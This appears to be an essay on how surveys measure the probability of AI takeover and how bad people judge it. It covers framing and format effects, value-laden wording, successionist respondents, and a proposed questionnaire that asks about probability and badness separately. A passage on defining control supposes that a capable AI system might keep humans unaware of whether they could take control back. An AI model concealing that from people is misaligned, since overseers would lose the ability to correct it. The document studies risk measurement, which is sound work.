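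In the first of their two experiments, Finucane and colleagues had people judge risks and benefits under time pressure, which left less time for analysis. The link between high benefit and low risk became stronger, as expected if people were relying on their feelings. In the second, the researchers gave people information meant to make them feel better or worse about a technology such as nuclear power, and people changed their judgments of both its risks and its benefits.

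These experiments show that feelings affect judgments of risk, but they don't establish that feelings affect the probability people give to a particular event. A rating of "risk", like the ratings of concern in the AI Impacts survey, can reflect either how likely an accident is or how much harm it would do.

If feelings do affect probabilities, people who dislike AI should give takeover a higher probability, because they would rate every danger from AI as more likely. For a successionist, the direction of the effect depends on how the survey presents the event. They might give a low probability if takeover appears in a list of risks, and a high one if "AI becomes the leading form of intelligence" appears in a list of benefits.

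| Explanation | Someone who dreads takeover | Someone who welcomes takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Weber's unequal costs | Answers too high | Answers too high, unless alarm would lead to a ban |
| Harris and colleagues' experiments | Answers too high if people can still act | No bias expected |
| Wishful thinking | Answers too low | Answers too high |
| Affect heuristic | Answers too high if they dislike AI | Answers too low if the question calls takeover a risk |

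The explanations differ on the direction of the bias, so nobody can correct a survey's results by adding or subtracting a few points. For people who dread takeover, the orchard experiments seem to me the best guide, because participants gave numerical probabilities of severe events and the experiments included repeats. For people who welcome takeover, the evidence best supports expecting little or no bias.

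An experiment on AI takeover couldn't simply copy the orchard experiment, where poison doesn't change how many of the trees are yellow. If one group reads about a takeover by kind AI systems and another about a takeover by cruel ones, the two groups are forecasting different events, so their answers might reasonably differ. Comparing people who already fear takeover with people who don't wouldn't answer the question either, because many who fear it presumably do so partly because they think it likely.

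### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it changed only how people gave their answers. In a survey alongside its 2022 tournament, it asked 912 college graduates for probabilities as percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" after seeing ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

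| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

When members of the public answered in percentages, their median estimate for human extinction this century was close to the tournament experts' 6%, but when they answered in odds, it was lower than the chance that a given baby will become president.

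The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. One reader of the results suggested that odds remind people of lotteries, while percentages remind them of elections, where most of the numbers lie between 5% and 95%. Another suspected that the examples were responsible, and proposed testing odds with common examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five, against percentages with very rare ones. Either way it is a framing effect, because the chance of extinction is the same however a person writes it down.

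The drop in probability estimates is not evidence of value judgments. Both versions of the question named the same event, neither asked whether it would be bad, and the respondents came from the same sample. Values could explain the drop only if people cared much less about extinction after reading about lightning, and this made them think it less likely. Severity can't explain the drop either, since extinction is equally severe in both versions.

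An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised everyone there but that it probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the issue agreed, but pointed out that an effect much smaller than a factor of 750,000 could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' 3% by a factor of only 1,000, it would become 0.003%. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a comment on the institute's plans for further research, suggests recalculating the tournament's results without the forecasters who handle small probabilities badly.

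### Do AI researchers who write 5% mean 5%?

The result raises a question about the AI Impacts surveys, in which researchers answer in percentages and the median answers are 5% or 10%. Researchers who write 5% may mean something like one in a million. Katja Grace gives several reasons to doubt this in AI Impacts' reply to critics.

Grace's first point is about rounding. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, so rounding probably doesn't explain an answer of 5%. Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would leave the median unchanged and barely change the mean.

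Her second point is that many researchers gave higher answers, such as 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they meant what they wrote while almost everyone who wrote 5% meant less than 1%.

Grace also notes that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the enormous drop only once. Even if it is real and widespread, the lower answers aren't necessarily more reliable. If people who encountered other rare events came to prefer the lower numbers, those who had thought longest about AI should give lower answers than the rest. But in the survey, researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or slightly higher answers.

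The argument about rounding is weaker than it looks, because the public's median was also 5%. Those respondents didn't answer 0% or 1% when they had to give a percentage, yet the median in the follow-up was 1 in 15 million. They may have had no particular number in mind and used 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The higher answers and the evidence from researchers who had thought hard about the subject are more persuasive, and AI researchers are surely more comfortable with numbers than the average graduate. Grace is probably right that most AI researchers don't mean one in a million. But a researcher who answers 5% could easily mean 1% or 2%, and only a test of both formats on AI researchers would show how common this is.

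### What a difference of a few points can show

The drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million amounts to halving the answer more than nineteen times. If the people who don't mind takeover lowered a survey's median from 10% to 5%, as in the earlier example with eleven respondents, they would halve it once. Even a small part of the format effect could hide a change of that size.

This matters most when comparing surveys with different answer formats. The format alone could explain a difference of a few points between their medians, whatever the respondents think about the value of the future.

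Comparisons within one survey are safer. AI Impacts assigned its question variants at random and used the same answer format for each, so the format alone can't have caused the gap between them, though it could still have affected the gap's size. A respondent who feels that losing control of AI is slightly more likely than some other disaster would naturally move from 5% to 10% on a percentage scale, but might move from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 8 million when giving odds.

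A format can also produce percentages that aren't probabilities. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 to a panel of experts and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. Its report presented the average answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that someone who thinks 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that share. The institute then changed the report to describe the answers as predicted shares of the panel.

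In the same exchange, Bouchard cited the 750,000-fold drop as an example of bias from question wording. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that it mainly reflects the difficulty of measuring very low probabilities, which is a separate problem. The institute is now using the expert panel itself to test how it frames questions and collects answers.

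## Ways to ask about probability and badness separately

The table below compares the main questions described so far. The last column shows whether researchers asked about conditional badness, which is how bad a respondent thinks an outcome would be if it happened.

| Instrument | Event or value? | Whose good counts | Deadline | Conditional badness asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's poll | Value | Humanity's | None | No |
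| AI Impacts, five options | Value | Humanity's | None | No |
| AI Impacts, extinction or disempowerment | Event, apart from "severe" | Not stated | None, or 100 years | No |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Event | Doesn't arise | 2100 | No |
| Adversarial collaboration, existential catastrophe | Event | Doesn't arise | 2100 | No |
| Adversarial collaboration, displacement | Event | Doesn't arise | Respondent names a year | No |
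| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey | Value | Respondent decides | None | No |
| Bensinger's survey | Value | Respondent decides | None | No |
| Summit on Existential Security | Event | Doesn't arise | 2100 | No |
| Carlsmith's six premises | Five events, then a value | Respondent decides | 2070 | Only as a probability |
| Effective Altruism Forum poll | Scenarios in order of severity | Respondent decides | None | Only where "doom" begins |

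None of these instruments collected both a probability of AI takeover and a rating of its badness from the same person. Carlsmith's sixth premise comes close, but the answer is a probability rather than a rating. The forum poll, with 21 respondents, came about as close as any of the professional surveys.

Most of the event questions have a deadline, but Carlsmith's is the only value question with one. Someone can check on 1 January 2101 whether 5,000 people are alive, but no date would settle whether the future was worth less than it could have been. So anyone who compares an event survey with a value survey is also comparing different periods. A person who dreads takeover but expects it in 2150 would give a low probability on the dated event question and a high one on the undated value question. A successionist who expects takeover in 2050 would do the reverse.

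### How large and how good: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked about the size and the value of AI's effect separately in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the panel whose scenario question Bouchard criticised. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the US public answer a new set of LEAP questions about every month. In the April and May 2026 round, the institute asked them how much AI would change the world and, in a separate question, whether its effect would be good.

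*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a question that used the "technological Richter scale", which the statistician Nate Silver modelled on the scale for earthquakes. Panellists gave the probability that AI's "net impact on human society" by the end of 2040 would reach each level from 5 to 10. Level 5 is comparable to the impact of a leading brand of windscreen wipers, level 8 to that of electricity, and level 10 to that of the rise of humans. The impact at each level is meant to be roughly ten times as large as at the level below.

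On average, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. The superforecasters' figures were almost the same, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The next table gives further results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). (The first row covers only people who had also answered the question in 2025.)

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
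|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected level of impact by 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Expect a somewhat or very positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Expect people to become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Expect people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Silver's definition of level 10, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, covers AI taking over humanity's dominant position as well as other kinds of technological singularity. If the experts applied it, their average probability of AI takeover by 2040 can't be above 11%. It could be far lower, because level 10 includes singularities in which people stay in charge. The word "net" adds some doubt, since a literal reader might subtract AI's harms from its benefits and give a low level to a future with plenty of both.

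Do the people who expect the largest impact expect it to be good? The published averages can't answer this. Imagine a panel of 100 experts in which 20 give level 10 a 50% chance and the other 80 give it 1.25%. The average is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1.25% = 11%

Suppose that 58 of the 100 expect AI to have a positive effect. The 20 people who take level 10 seriously could all be among those 58, or all be among the other 42. The institute would publish the same 11% and 58% in both cases, so readers couldn't tell whether the people who expect upheaval are looking forward to it.

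Comparing the three groups doesn't show whether people who expect more impact from AI are also more positive about it. The public expects the least impact and is the least positive, but superforecasters expect slightly less impact than experts and are more positive.

The Forecasting Research Institute could settle this with data it already has, by reporting the second answer separately for people who gave high and low answers to the first. In the next round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it made a similar calculation for each panellist, dividing their probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. In a scenario with rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI.

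Even that breakdown would leave a gap, because one question is about human society in 2040 and the other is about the United States over twenty years. The second also doesn't cover how good AI's effect would be at a particular level. A panellist might think level 8 would be very good and level 10 a disaster, give level 10 a 10% chance, and reasonably answer "somewhat positive".

Silver's own chart is closer to what a survey needs, because it divides each level into good and bad outcomes. The odds are even at level 10. Mowshowitz thinks they are worse than that, but puts the chance of a substantially good outcome at 90% or more if AI stops at level 7. He also complains that most people who say AI will turn out fine mean that it won't reach level 10, not that humanity would come through level 10 safely, and he would like them to say so.

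The catastrophe questions did include a condition, the speed of AI progress by 2030. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 if progress is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow. To calculate an overall probability, an analyst would also need each expert's probability of rapid progress. The panel's original scenario question can't be used for this, because it asked experts to predict what share of panellists would choose each scenario. A takeover that killed no one would again not count as a catastrophe.

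A later round used measurable stand-ins for a good future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 85 if it is slow. But forecasters expect people's average rating of their own lives, now 5.44 out of 10, to stay nearly flat until 2040 in either case. Whether rapid progress looks good therefore depends on the measure, and none of these measures would show who is in control.

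The wording or the sample also matters a good deal for the simpler question. When the Pew Research Center asked how AI would affect the US over the next twenty years, 56% of experts were positive, almost the same as in LEAP, but only 17% of the public were, compared with 42% in LEAP. A third of Pew's public respondents chose "equally positive and negative". LEAP's public sample consists largely of highly engaged participants from the institute's earlier projects, reweighted to resemble the US population, and people who enjoy forecasting may well view AI more favorably.

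### Losing control and destroying humanity: the Yahoo/YouGov poll

In October 2025 the polling company YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 US adults for Yahoo. Respondents rated how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". Two of the predictions separate loss of control from disaster:

- AI will advance so far intellectually that "humans won't be able to control it anymore": 63% said very or somewhat likely.
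- "AI will destroy humanity": 53% said very or somewhat likely.

A newspaper that reported only the second figure would miss some people who expect loss of control. At least 10% of the sample (63% − 53%) must have rated loss of control likely and destruction unlikely. The share could be as high as 47%, which is everyone who thought destruction unlikely. As with LEAP, the pollster could find the exact share by comparing each person's two answers.

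Even the exact number wouldn't show how many Americans would accept AI rule. Somebody in this group might expect uncontrollable AI to be pleasant, or to ruin people's lives without quite destroying humanity. The poll has two event questions, more or less, and no question about how bad the first event would be. ("Destroy" is also an odd word for a peaceful succession, so a successionist might call destruction unlikely while expecting no humans to be left.)

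The poll did ask a general question about AI's effect on humanity: 47% said mostly negative, 10% mostly positive, 29% equally positive and negative, and 13% were not sure. So at least 6% of the sample thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity but didn't call its effect mostly negative. Some of them may be successionists, but many people probably use "somewhat likely" for anything they can imagine happening, which could also explain the overlap. In the same list of predictions, 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", so at least 24% must have rated both this and AI becoming too intellectually advanced to control as likely, though the two can hardly both be more probable than not.

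A newer poll went back to a single question. In September 2026, Politico asked 2,064 US adults about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The total of 63% doesn't show that fear has risen ten points since the Yahoo poll, because a person can see a "moderate" risk of something they consider unlikely.

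Asking about concern as well as likelihood isn't enough either, because concern rises with likelihood and so can't measure conditional badness. In an older YouGov poll about human extinction from any cause, 30% of adults under 30 and 13% of those aged 65 and over thought humanity at least somewhat likely to end within ten years. The gap in concern was about twice as large, with 62% of the younger group and 29% of the older group concerned. Besides thinking extinction more likely, young people may be more concerned because they mind it more or because they expect to be alive for it.

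### Asking how bad an outcome would be

The obvious way to ask about conditional badness is to start the question with "if". In an earlier US survey, reproduced in GovAI's *Appendix B*, respondents first estimated how likely a global risk was to occur within ten years. They then answered, "If [it] were to happen, what would be the size of the negative impact", on a scale from minimal to catastrophic. Of the 573 people who answered for AI, roughly 35% expected a severe or catastrophic impact, 28% a moderate one and 22% a minimal or minor one.

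Using two separate questions is right, but the event was "harmful consequences" of AI, defined as causing "widespread harm" to humans, the economy and the environment. Respondents had therefore judged the outcome bad before the second question, which had no answer for a positive impact. A successionist could only have said that harmful consequences were unlikely. It is also hard to know what the 22% who chose a minor impact meant, since the harm was defined as widespread.

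Researchers can also define the badness themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts, nearly all with at least two years' work on AI risk, to assess 24 kinds of risk. They gave the probability of each of five levels of harm, from minor to catastrophic. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts think 18 of the 24 risks are more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years.

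With fixed severity levels, two experts who both say 10% mean roughly the same thing. But the levels contain many value judgments. The catastrophic level defined by MIT FutureTech, a research group, includes more than a million deaths, financial losses of at least $100 billion, and authoritarian lock-in. A disaster as expensive as Hurricane Katrina would qualify on cost alone. An expert who thinks a million deaths are far worse than a very expensive hurricane has no way to express this.

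In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) left probability out of their questions. They surveyed 2,507 people, including members of the British and American public and British students. The main design asked participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Anyone who chose the latter regards extinction as uniquely bad, because the last fifth of deaths matters more to them than the first four fifths.

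Most participants thought humanity should prevent extinction, but most picked the first difference. Other participants read altered versions, and four changes made people more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad:

- The catastrophe struck an animal species instead of humans.
- It made people infertile instead of killing them.
- The instructions told participants to consider the long-term consequences.
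- Humanity would otherwise have gone on to a utopian future.

When told that humanity's survival would lead to a utopia, most people found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate death and suffering and think less about the generations who would never exist.

Researchers should expect answers about AI takeover to be just as sensitive to how the outcome is described. "AI replaces humanity" may make one respondent think of mass killing and another of falling birth rates, and the experiments suggest that they would weigh the future differently as a result. Researchers would have to describe whether and how people die, and what happens afterwards.

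The experiments didn't include any successors to humanity, which limits what we can learn from them about replacement by AI. Someone who finds extinction uniquely bad because it prevents a wonderful future might accept it fairly easily if AI systems could have that future instead. Someone who cares mainly about the deaths would not, however happy the AI systems were. So even if someone rates extinction as very bad, we can't infer what they think of being replaced.

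### A questionnaire in four steps

A survey that kept probability and badness apart from start to finish might work as follows.

1. **Takeover.** Respondents give the probability that, by the end of 2100, AI systems will have decisive control over the world and humans will be unable to take it back, whether or not anyone dies. Greenblatt's test, whether AI systems could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to, would make this more concrete.
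2. **What follows.** Respondents assume that takeover has happened and divide 100% among several futures. Each describes what becomes of humans and what kind of AI systems succeed them, and a final option allows for something else.
3. **Ratings.** Respondents rate each future from −10 (extremely bad) to +10 (extremely good), with 0 for a future as good as one in which people stay in control. They do this twice, once for the people alive at the time of takeover and once for the future overall.
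4. **The combined figure.** The analyst calculates it, so nobody has to multiply in their head or decide what "catastrophe" means.

Here are invented answers from a successionist who gives takeover an 80% chance and a worried respondent who gives it 10%. Each rating cell shows the rating for living people, then the overall rating.

| Future, given takeover | Successionist: chance | Successionist: ratings | Worried: chance | Worried: ratings |
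|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill everyone and experience nothing themselves | 10% | −10, −10 | 50% | −10, −10 |
| AI systems kill everyone and lead rich conscious lives | 15% | −10, −3 | 30% | −10, −9 |
| People live well but stop having children, and conscious AI systems carry on | 45% | +3, +9 | 10% | +1, −6 |
| People live well under AI rule indefinitely, alongside conscious AI systems | 30% | +6, +8 | 10% | +4, −2 |

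Suppose the analyst counts a rating of −8 or lower as extremely bad. By the overall ratings, only the first future qualifies for the successionist, and the first two qualify for the worried respondent:

Successionist: 80% × 10% = 8%

Worried respondent: 10% × (50% + 30%) = 8%

If both respondents had answered a single question about extremely bad outcomes from takeover, and had multiplied correctly, both would have said 8%. Based on their ratings for living people, the successionist's figure is 80% × 25% = 20%, while the worried respondent's is still 8%. The successionist therefore gives a probability two and a half times as high that AI systems will kill everyone. The successionist also puts the chance that humans disappear by any of these routes at 56%, compared with the worried respondent's 9%.

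The analyst can also combine one person's forecasts with the other's overall ratings.

| | Successionist's ratings | Worried respondent's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Successionist's forecasts | 8% | 20% |
| Worried respondent's forecasts | 5% | 8% |

Only the values change along each row, and only the forecasts change down each column. The top right cell is the most useful for a government whose citizens mostly share the worried respondent's values. If that government trusted the successionist's forecasts, it should plan for a 20% risk, even though the successionist would have answered 8%.

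The cut-off of −8 is arbitrary, and moving it to −3 would raise the successionist's figure to 20% but the worried respondent's only to 9%. An average rating needs no cut-off. If the analyst averages the overall ratings, weighted by their chances, and multiplies the result by the probability of takeover, the successionist gets +4.0 and the worried respondent about −0.9, which shows that the successionist is hoping for takeover. I would publish the individual answers and let readers choose their own formula.

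The questionnaire also separates two kinds of uncertainty. Respondents who don't know whether AI systems will be conscious can divide their probability between the first two futures. Uncertainty about whether conscious AI systems would make up for the loss of humanity affects their ratings instead. But a respondent torn between −10 and +10 might write 0, the same answer as someone who is indifferent. Letting people give a range would help distinguish the two.

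These steps cover only what happens after takeover. To estimate the total risk from AI, researchers would have to repeat the second and third steps for a world without a takeover, where people might still use AI to build pathogens or run dictatorships.

### What separate questions would cost

The first drawback is the time required. With the "something else" option, respondents give up to 16 numbers, compared with one in an ordinary survey. LEAP's experts take about 30 to 40 minutes to answer five or six questions, including written reasons, and the institute pays them about $167 per survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The AI Impacts survey takes about half as long. Busy researchers might skip the long version, and those who completed it might be the ones who already cared about the subject. Giving some questions to only a random part of the sample, as AI Impacts does,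 would reduce the burden.

People may also misunderstand scenarios they have never thought about. LEAP's designers had to discard a question about the share of school hours that pupils would spend with AI tutors, because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. This happened even though the question had been extensively vetted and school is a familiar subject. Few respondents will have a settled opinion on a world of conscious machines and no children, and Schubert and colleagues' results suggest that small changes to the description would alter the ratings.

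Control is harder to define than death. A question could ask whether humans could take control back, but people might never try, and a sufficiently capable AI system might prefer them not to know whether they could. One solution is to let a panel decide. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The same form would work for takeover, but forecasters would then be predicting the panel's opinion, and the panellists, like anyone else, could miss a gradual loss of control.

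A badness rating, such as −6, can't be scored because there is no outcome to compare it with. LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If takeover happens, the successionist's 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the worried respondent's 10% scores 0.81. Forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting the probability they believe.

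When a question has no known answer, forecasting researchers can compare each person's answer with other people's. The institute is still testing which method of doing this works best. These methods make sense for forecasts because other well-informed people's estimates are some evidence of the truth. They are harder to justify for values, since a successionist isn't necessarily mistaken when everyone else disagrees.

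I don't think this objection is decisive. Respondents only have to rate honestly, and anonymous respondents have little reason to lie. Named respondents do have a reason. For example, an AI company executive who would be content to see humanity replaced is unlikely to put +9 beside their name.

### Reasons to keep a single evaluative question

Anyone can answer a single question about an "extremely bad" outcome in a minute, without learning the difference between takeover and displacement. Replacing AI Impacts' version would also end the longest series of AI researchers' answers on the subject.

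The answer to a single broad question can also reflect harms that nobody thought to list. One of Bensinger's respondents imagined a future in which AI systems reshape people's preferences. The questionnaire above has no row for that future, and the "something else" option covers it only for respondents who think of it themselves. A broad question also lets people include fears they couldn't describe precisely enough for a forecasting tournament.

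Adding up many small estimates introduces its own errors, as the reviewers of Carlsmith's argument pointed out. The best survey would probably include both a direct question and the list of futures, so that the direct answer can be used to check the calculated one. The direct question would come first so that the list doesn't influence the answer.

Suppose the successionist gives a direct answer of 14% to the question about extremely bad outcomes, and the analyst calculates 8%. The researcher can ask whether the other six points come from disasters without takeover, a harm missing from the list, or a failure to multiply. If the direct answer is 56%, the successionist has probably ignored their own values and read "extremely bad" as "human extinction", following the example in AI Impacts' wording.
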